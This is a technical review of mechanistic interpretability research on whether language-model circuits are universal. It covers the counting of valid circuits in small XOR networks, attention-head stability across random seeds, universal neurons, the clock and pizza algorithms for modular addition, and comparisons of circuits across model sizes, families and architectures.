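Even a tiny network can have many valid circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

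They next asked which logical operations each neuron in a circuit could represent, given the operations they had assigned to the neurons before it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and each version needs different intermediate steps. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations.

They also worked in the other direction, proposing two algorithms and then searching the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped the neurons' states between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 possible locations in total.

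The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which may constrain them in a similar way, but they also have far more components that could provide alternatives.

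These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because they treat two subgraphs as different circuits even if they differ only by a spare connection. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They acknowledge that their networks and tasks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

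The copying study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provides some evidence that the problem doesn't disappear, since ACDC found many different circuits that worked about equally well in Pythia. But the XOR results are a reason for caution about the "one mechanism" claim, because two different algorithms both matched the same network perfectly. So even when circuits produce the same answers and pass tests with swapped states, the algorithm may still be undetermined.

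### When the circuit changes with the prompt

Changing word frequency alters a prompt only mildly, because its structure stays the same. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into families that matched the prompt templates, which differ in features such as the order of the names. A mover head could also carry quite different internal signals in different templates while still copying the name.

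These families may reflect real differences in how the model handles each template. But Franco's group did not run one family's circuits on another family's prompts, so the differences could also be the kind that appeared between frequency bands. Separately, the finding about mover heads means that even when a component and its role are shared, the signals that direct it may take a different form.

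Some differences within a task appear to be real. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different internal computations.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats changes in circuitry as a possible sign that a model will generalise poorly. The idea is that a model which has learned a general procedure should use it consistently. Instead of deciding which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge e a score:

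c(e) = average error without e − average error with e

Sun then ranks the edges by score for each version of a task and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the edges have the same order of importance in both versions.

One case study tested Gemma 2 2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 combinations of lengths formed about five groups, including one where the first number was longer and another where the second was longer. The order also affected accuracy, which was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the order was reversed. Sun concludes that the model doesn't use the fact that a + b equals b + a.

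The difference in accuracy supports that conclusion without any circuit analysis, and what the edge scores add is less clear. The scores might differ because the model uses different procedures, or because it makes more errors on some sums, which could change which edges affect the average error. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same procedure, but thinks it reasonable to count this against a model, arguing that models with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. The copying results make that assumption doubtful, because the larger Pythia models had less consistent circuits than the smallest one but copied far more accurately.

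A case study of logical expressions in phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, also shows that a change in circuitry doesn't always mean the same thing. Adding parentheses to expressions that contain only "not" never changes the answer, but it changed the edge rankings and lowered accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", adding parentheses also changed the rankings, but accuracy stayed fairly stable. Sun argues that different circuits are appropriate there because parentheses can change the order of evaluation. A researcher would therefore need to know whether two versions of a task call for different processing before treating a change in circuitry as a warning sign.

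### Testing a circuit on the other condition

Before calling two mechanisms different, researchers should run each circuit on the other condition's inputs. They should test both circuits on the same inputs, because otherwise a harder condition can look like a failure of transfer. The signals outside the circuit should also come from the condition under test, which was not the case in Mondorf's experiments. Researchers also need to repeat the circuit search within each condition to measure how much circuits vary when the condition stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion or more parameters.

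If both circuits work well on both conditions, their structural differences are not good evidence of separate mechanisms. If only one transfers, it may be larger or include the parts the other relies on. The repeat circuit in Mondorf's model, for example, seemed to include much of what copying requires. If neither transfers, separate mechanisms become more likely, but each circuit could still lack just one essential connection. Ablating each circuit's distinctive parts in the full model can help resolve this. If the mechanisms are separate, each ablation should harm performance on one condition but not the other, as it did for the two rules in the two-rule models.

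Hanna's and Kisako's groups already did part of this test by running language circuits on other kinds of task, so their evidence for separate mechanisms doesn't depend on low overlap alone. The same check isn't possible for Xu's claim that three models use different circuits to continue sequences, because a circuit from one model can't run in another.

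## Retraining the same model from a new random start

Researchers can't move a circuit from one model into another, so they test universality by comparing parts that each model learned separately. The cleanest comparison is between two training runs with the same architecture and dataset but different random seeds. If the runs learn different parts, neither the data nor the architecture can explain the difference. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assumed that a new seed is the smallest change a researcher can make, so they expected the similarity between seeds to set a rough upper limit on the similarity between models that differ more. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a Llama model differs from a Pythia model any more than two runs of Pythia differ from each other.

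Few studies compare circuits across models that differ only in their random seed. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from another seed. One reason is that most developers release only a version trained from one seed. Trott suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 suites for individual researchers, but thinks institutions will probably have to coordinate to close the gap.

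### Matching parts by behaviour

The order of heads within a layer, and of neurons within an MLP block, is arbitrary, so head 9.6 in one run has no special relation to head 9.6 in another. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and pair the heads or neurons that behave most alike.

A head's attention pattern is its easiest behaviour to compare across runs. The pattern is a grid of weights whose rows and columns are the tokens of the prompt, so they mean the same thing in every run. The vectors that a head writes are harder to compare, because each run can use different directions in the residual stream. Comparing only attention patterns leaves these vectors out.

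### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style transformer. Twenty-four of them varied in the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they had MLP blocks, and which of two optimisers (the algorithms that update a model's weights during training) they used. The group trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of web text and code. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, trained from five seeds on 9 billion tokens.

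Their stability score for a head works as follows:

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts.
2. Compare the head's attention grid with that of every head in the same layer of the other model. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two grids have the same proportions.
3. Average over the prompts and keep the best match.
4. Repeat with every other seed and average the results.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end of the network. Most of the deeper configurations had a similar dip. In the eight-layer and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was generally wider in deeper models.

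A head's counterpart might be in another layer. According to *Position*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most responsible for working out the sense of an ambiguous word were in different layers in different seeds. Bali's group therefore repeated the matching with heads from all layers as candidates. Scores rose slightly, as they must with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

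The dip has another possible explanation. The group also compared heads within a single model and found that those in early and late layers resemble each other more than those in the middle do. In a layer where most heads look alike, any head will have a close match in another run, even if the roles are distributed quite differently. The score doesn't correct for this. A fairer measure would subtract a head's similarity to an arbitrary head in the matching layer. The early layers may still be more reproducible, but the figures of 1.0 and 0.70 probably exaggerate the difference.

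The same problem affects the finding that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the current one, their grids have a cosine similarity of 0.20 on a five-token prompt but only 0.02 on a fifty-token prompt, although neither head has changed. This effect could explain some of the decline.

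### Weight decay, importance and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues compared two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It made heads more stable in the eight-layer and twelve-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but had little effect in the shallower models with MLP blocks. Switching to AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text.

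The group tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. That correlation ranges from −0.03 to −0.96 among the models with at least four layers, and in the two-layer models it is uninformative because it compares only two points. The optimiser experiment is better evidence because it changes the training directly, but it's less clear why stability rises. Smaller query weights also tend to spread attention more evenly, and even patterns look alike whatever the heads are doing. Some of the gain may therefore come from heads becoming less distinctive rather than from heads taking the same roles more consistently across runs.

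Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads contribute to the model's predictions. They set each head's output to zero and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then correlated this increase with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers, where removing an unstable head did relatively more harm. The group concludes that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate. That conclusion is too strong for correlations based on 8 to 16 heads per layer and 100 short prompts, but the results give some reason to doubt that unstable heads do nothing useful.

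The group found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both models and ignores rotations of the stream. This stability would help explain how models with different heads give similar outputs. However, a CKA score and a cosine similarity between attention grids are on different scales, so we can't infer much from one being higher. CKA also compares the whole stream at once, while the head score requires each head to have its own counterpart. CKA can understate similarity too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on comparing representations, notes that CKA can stay low between two networks that store the same features if each packs many features into few dimensions.

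Bali's group didn't trace any circuits, so attention patterns that differ between training runs could still belong to circuits that work the same way. This matters for the case studies because the inhibition heads that help GPT-2 small pick the recipient's name are in the eighth and ninth of its twelve layers, within the range where stability was lowest.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested this task in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ only in seed. In each model, it took the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 subsets of them, replacing their outputs with those from another prompt, to look for the smallest subset that transferred the relevant information with a success rate above 0.95. The five models needed two or three heads. In one language model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, so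 a new seed changed the count no more than further training did. Because the threshold is fixed, a tiny difference in success rate can also add a head to the count. By this measure the seeds are fairly similar, but the number of heads doesn't show whether the heads have the same roles in each model.

### Neurons that recur

In the main earlier study, from 2024, Gurnee's group compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2 small, each trained from a different seed, and did the same for GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they then found the neuron in each of the other four copies whose activation correlated with it most strongly.

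With thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance. The group therefore also measured the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, and subtracted it:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a mixture)

They called a neuron universal if the average for its best matches was more than 0.5 above the average for mixtures. With invented numbers, a neuron averaging 0.85 for its best matches and 0.30 for mixtures would qualify, but one averaging 0.60 and 0.30 would not.

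In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified as universal, just over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but did not settle the question. The subtracted baseline may also differ between models. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that keeping the baseline fixed across model sizes would separate its effect from a real difference in universality.

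The group admits that the cut-off of 0.5 has no principled basis. But the neurons above it weren't accidental matches with one particular run, since a neuron that had a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all four. Many also had recognisable roles:

| Kind of neuron | When it is active |
|---|---|
| Single-token | On one particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | On a letter, and more weakly on tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters have one) |
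| Previous-token | When the token before has some property, such as containing a comma |
| Position | At certain positions in the text, whatever the words |
| Grammar | On negation, plurals or particular verb forms |
| Topic | In medical text, for example, or on places in Japan |

Several neurons often had the same role. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. There are therefore fewer distinct recurring features than universal neurons.

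The seeds could still have much in common despite the low share, because a model can represent a feature as a combination of many neurons. This test would miss such a feature even if every seed had learned it. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

Neurons' effects on the output showed more regularity than their activation patterns. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the logits of such a set become much more common. All five seeds showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters were largely similar. So different models can have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths even when most individual neurons have no close counterpart.

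Two rarer kinds of neuron affect the model less directly. "Entropy neurons" hardly change the ranking of the predictions but make the model more or less confident in them. Other neurons weaken an attention head's effect by making it attend to the opening marker, from which it copies very little. The group confirmed both effects by intervening on example neurons, mostly in one of the GPT-2 medium models.

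A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, and over 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, most of all in the first layer. These few recurring neurons are therefore useful, but most of the models' computation must depend on the other neurons.

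### Group operations and the choices within an algorithm

In language models, it is hard to tell whether two different sets of parts carry out the same algorithm. This is easier in small networks trained on mathematics, where researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues trained such networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their distinction between strong and weak universality comes from this work. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given reorderings *a* and *b*, the network had to name the single reordering *c* that has the same effect as both.

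The proposed algorithm turns each reordering into a matrix, ρ, such that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined reordering.
3. Score each candidate *c* by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is right.

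Mathematicians have several ways to assign such matrices, called representations. The simplest, the sign representation, gives each reordering a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd reorderings always combine into an even one, for example, so the sign rules out half the possible answers but isn't enough to determine which of the rest is correct. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer exactly.

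A network can use any combination of representations, and the combination varied between seeds. Over 50 runs with the same architecture and data, most networks used two, usually sign and standard, but some used more. Of the other four available representations, three appeared less often and one never appeared. The order in which networks learned them also varied. Simpler representations were generally more common, but not always.

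The researchers' account fits their main network well. Scores from only the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the full logits with those scores lowered the test loss by 70%. The researchers found the same algorithm in networks trained on six other mathematical groups, with four seeds for each architecture.

But the common algorithm is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and explained them by a different kind of circuit. The evidence that all seeds share an algorithm therefore depends on which account is right.

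### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, is one of these group operations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found two procedures, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" algorithm, identified in earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling this angle also gives 30°. So the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre,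 and the region around that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

If A, B and C are the angles of the two inputs and a candidate answer, the scores are:

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the answer less certain when the inputs are far apart.

| Sum | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock: lead over the nearest wrong answer | Pizza: the same lead |
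|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

When the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are, their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum, so the pizza method can't determine the sum. The networks therefore use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong's group kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each isolated circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

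The algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its attention. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only averages and absolute values. The group varied how much a network learned its attention weights instead of using constant ones. As attention went from mostly constant to mostly learned, the algorithm changed sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, the change required more learned attention.

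Zhong and colleagues say that small changes in initialisation can also change the algorithm, but their main experiments vary the architecture, so Chughtai's 50 runs are better evidence of what changing the seed alone can do. Still, Zhong and colleagues found a wide range of solutions. Among their one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% had neatly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which they left for later study.

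### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues reply that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split some sums into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The hours that leave a given remainder form a set called a coset, and the only hour in both cosets is 1.

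This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. The group proposes that networks instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on a rearranged circle. For example, when a network adds 10 and 2 modulo 11, one neuron might be active when the answer is near 1 in the usual order, which means 10, 0, 1, 2 or 3. Another might use a circle that goes up in threes (0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8) and be active for 6, 9, 1, 4 or 7. Neither neuron identifies the answer alone, but 1 is the only number in both sets. Real neurons respond in smooth waves, so their contributions add up to a peak at the right number.

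The group trained multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of feed-forward layers) and Zhong's clock and pizza architectures, with one to four layers. First-layer neurons in all three kinds of network followed similar simple waves once the group suitably reordered the numbers. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy in most training settings, though later layers of the transformers needed extra terms. The group also proved that the number of wave frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks roughly followed this pattern.

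The abstract algorithm is a looser description than clock or pizza, but it would not fit every network that adds correctly. A network that had memorised a table of sums would have no approximate cosets, and the replacement test could have failed. The abstract algorithm also explains why clock and pizza networks contain such similar neurons, while treating clock and pizza as separate algorithms does not.

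But it leaves out differences that someone would need to know about to predict a network's errors or edit it. A single pizza circle fails on opposite numbers, unlike a single clock circle. A clock network also depends on learned attention, while a pizza network works with attention held constant. McCracken and colleagues accept this kind of variation, comparing it to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The result therefore strengthens the case for weak universality but not for the strong form, because the circuits still differ and the frequencies that networks learn can too.

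The algorithm's scope is also uncertain. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the logarithm of that count. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces this so much. They tested transformers only with fully constant or fully learned attention, not with the hybrids that Zhong's group thought possible. The researchers extend the claim to reorderings by arguing that Stander's circuits are a special case of approximate cosets, but this remains a conjecture for other mathematical groups.

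*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives an even more general description. Two inputs on circles together define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. The paper hypothesizes that all these networks approximate the same map from the torus to a circle, though they break it up in different ways. That map is modular addition written in angles. Any network that starts from circles and adds correctly must approximate it, so at this level the clock and the pizza are the same almost by definition.

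## Comparing model sizes, families and architectures

Models that differ only in their random seed can use different attention heads for the same function. Models of different sizes have different numbers of components, and models from different developers usually differ in their training text, training method and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Some architectures have no attention heads. Comparisons within a single model family are the easiest to interpret because those models differ mainly in size.

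### One algorithm with changing heads

*Pythia* (2023) introduced the Pythia models, which share an architecture and were trained on text in a consistent order. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier. At each checkpoint, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a small circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

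Individual heads in Pythia-160M changed roles during training, but the model's performance stayed stable. Head 4.6 became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, the group needed a test that didn't depend on particular heads. They did this only for IOI. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, which has much the same stages as the one in GPT-2 small. Then they used path patching to measure how much each stage depended on the expected kind of head:

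ratio = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads that could influence the stage

| Heads with the expected role | What they influence |
|---|---|
| Mover and copy-suppression heads | The logits |
| Inhibition heads | The mover heads |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | The inhibition heads |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inhibition heads have a total effect of 1.2 on the mover heads, and that all earlier heads together have an effect of 2.0. The ratio is 60%. If another head replaces one of the inhibition heads, the ratio stays the same. If a different mechanism starts to guide the mover heads, more of the effect comes from heads that don't behave like inhibition heads, and the ratio falls.

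Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed fairly steady in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The first was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. The models therefore seem to keep the same broad stages while the heads change. But a ratio of 50% leaves half of the influence on a stage unexplained, and the group defined the roles loosely. A head with a direct effect on the answer needed a copying score of only 10% to count as a mover head, whereas the main mover heads in GPT-2 small scored above 95%.

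The circuits also differed in some details. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. In all the Pythia circuits, copy suppression helped by lowering the logit of the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, it lowers the logit of the right answer instead. The negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium helps, however, so models in the same family can differ in this respect. Larger models also used more heads for the same role. The correlation between model size and the number of components in a circuit was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

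Heads with the same role tended to appear at similar points in training, regardless of model size. Mover heads, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The timing could be similar partly because all the models had been trained on the same text by then. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results are specific to Pythia, and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

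### Comparing algorithms without describing them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compared the Pythia models with GPT-2 models on IOI. Its method makes variants of each model by altering components outside the IOI circuit, which shouldn't change how the model does the task. It then checks whether two variants of one model have more similar internal states than a variant of that model and a variant of the other. The resulting score is called congruity:

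congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons, one starting from each model, and s counts the comparisons in which variants of the same model are the closer pair. If that is true of every comparison, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If it is true of only half, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, which means the test can't distinguish the models.

Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. The paper concludes that, for IOI, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B. However, the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M are a reason for caution.

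The low score between families is harder to interpret. The method correctly distinguished six hand-written algorithms for a simple task on lists of numbers, so it can detect such differences. But the GPT-2 and Pythia models had different tokenizers and training text, which could make their internal states differ even if they used the same algorithm. A better check would use separately trained models known to share an algorithm.

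### Using a small model to study a larger one

If circuits carry over between sizes, a small model should help researchers find the important parts of a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this with Llama-3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model has 528 heads and MLP blocks, and the larger one has 700. The group gave each component of the smaller model an importance score for a task, and multiplied the list of scores by a learned matrix W:

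predicted scores for the larger model = scores from the smaller model · W

To train W, they used the predicted scores to decide how much of each component's normal output to keep, and replaced the rest with its output on an altered prompt. They adjusted W to keep the larger model's predictions close to normal while preserving as few components as possible. For each task in the table, they trained W only on the other five tasks.

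The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and a random matrix gets 0.25.

| Task | Direct search in the larger model | Prediction from the smaller model | Control with scrambled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple-choice colour question | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
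| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

In the control, scrambling the smaller model's scores made the predictions worse on every task, which shows that the scores contain useful information. But for most tasks, the training set included a closely related one. The matrix for addition was trained on tasks that included subtraction, for example, and the colour question shares its answer format with the science questions. IOI had no closely related task in the training set, and its score was only slightly better than random.

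Meta made the two Llama models by pruning the same 8-billion-parameter model and then training them partly on the predictions of larger Llama models, so some of their parts may correspond because of this common origin. Transfer was weaker when the size difference was larger, and much weaker between Qwen2.5 models.

Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches for circuits use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. An early exception is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chooses the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The researchers used standard methods, including activation patching, to find a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter. Some heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers randomised the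 labels. The methods can therefore work on a model of this size, but that doesn't mean Chinchilla shares its circuit with smaller models.

### Comparing numbers in three families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared circuits across families using prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They chose six models that answered at least 98% of 1,000 such questions correctly. Four were Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the other two were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

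For each question with the answer "Yes", the group swapped the two numbers to create one with the answer "No". They then copied each head's output at the last token from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. An effect of 0.37 means the patch moved the model 37% of the way towards its original preference for "Yes".

| Model | Strongest head | Its effect | Effects of the next two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
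| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20, 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 |

To find where the answer first appears, the group used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Qwen2.5 3B, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed in the residual stream entering layer 24 but clearly separated after it. They were also separated in the outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7. Pushing either head's output along its main direction changed the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion, and often reversed it. The other Qwen models showed the same pattern at different layers.

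In Llama, the two kinds of prompt were separate by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal, whereas in Llama and Gemma many components contribute and the strongest heads mostly amplify an existing signal.

The patching results support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has about 2.6 times the effect of its second-strongest, compared with only 1.7 times in Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence about timing is also incomplete, because the group looked only at the two directions with the most variation. A weaker signal could already be present in the Qwen models before the layers they identified. A linear probe trained to predict the answer would be more likely to find it.

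The Qwen circuits may also be less alike than the paper suggests, because the evidence for similar connections is weaker than the evidence for similar heads in all four models. In the 3B model, path patching showed that head 20.12 feeds both main heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. Head 15.9 plays a similar part in the 1.7B model, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15. But the largest effect of any connection was 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.02 in the 4B model. The published connections for the 4B model also involve head 22.6, not the strongest head, 22.5.

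Tokenization could account for part of the difference between families. Judging by the token positions the group patched, Qwen and Gemma split a four-digit number into single digits, but Llama splits it into two tokens, so it may have to compare numbers differently. Tokenization can't explain why Gemma differs from Qwen. With only one model each from the Llama and Gemma families, it's difficult to know which differences are typical of a family. The group also didn't run path patching on either model, so it didn't establish what circuit they use instead.

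### Which layers process code

*What, Where, and How* compared two models for writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. It covered 58 features of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and import statements. For each one, it used some prompts that contained the construct itself and others that contained only its keyword, for example in a comment. It then calculated

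concept fraction = neurons active for the construct but not the keyword alone / all neurons active for the construct

If 200 neurons are active for a loop and 150 of them are also active for the word "for" in a comment, the concept fraction is 0.25.

The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction peaked in different layers, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model's peak was in a similar place for both languages. A researcher who found a construct in one model would therefore have to search again for the right layer in the other.

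The similar rankings are only limited evidence that the two models process the constructs in the same way. The paper points out that a keyword with many meanings outside code tends to have a low concept fraction. Both models read the same keywords, so this tendency alone could make their rankings similar.

The difference in layers also depends on how the study defined an active neuron. The study used the same cut-off in both models and at every layer, although typical activation sizes may vary across models and layers. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron counted as active. Linear probes could distinguish the construct from the keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information was available long before the peak.

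The study tested causal effects only for Python in Qwen, with no equivalent test for DeepSeek. For import, try, while and assert, ablating the neurons specific to the construct clearly affected the construct more than the keyword alone, and the difference was larger than with random neurons. The peak layer doesn't differ this much in every comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the circuits for different grading tasks overlapped mainly in the middle and late layers of all the models it evaluated.

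### Features shared with Mamba

Mamba language models have no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running summary of the text, called a state, and updates it at every token. A short convolution in each layer also mixes a token with the three before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile.

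Since the two models don't have matching parts, the group trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They made two further comparisons to see how much similarity to expect when the architecture stays the same.

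| Pythia features compared with | Average of the best correlations |
|---|---|
| Features of the same Pythia model, from retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

On this measure, changing the architecture made only slightly more difference than changing the seed. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures, so comparing neurons alone would not have revealed the similarity between features. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, even though Mamba has twice as many layers. Results with RWKV, another architecture, were similar.

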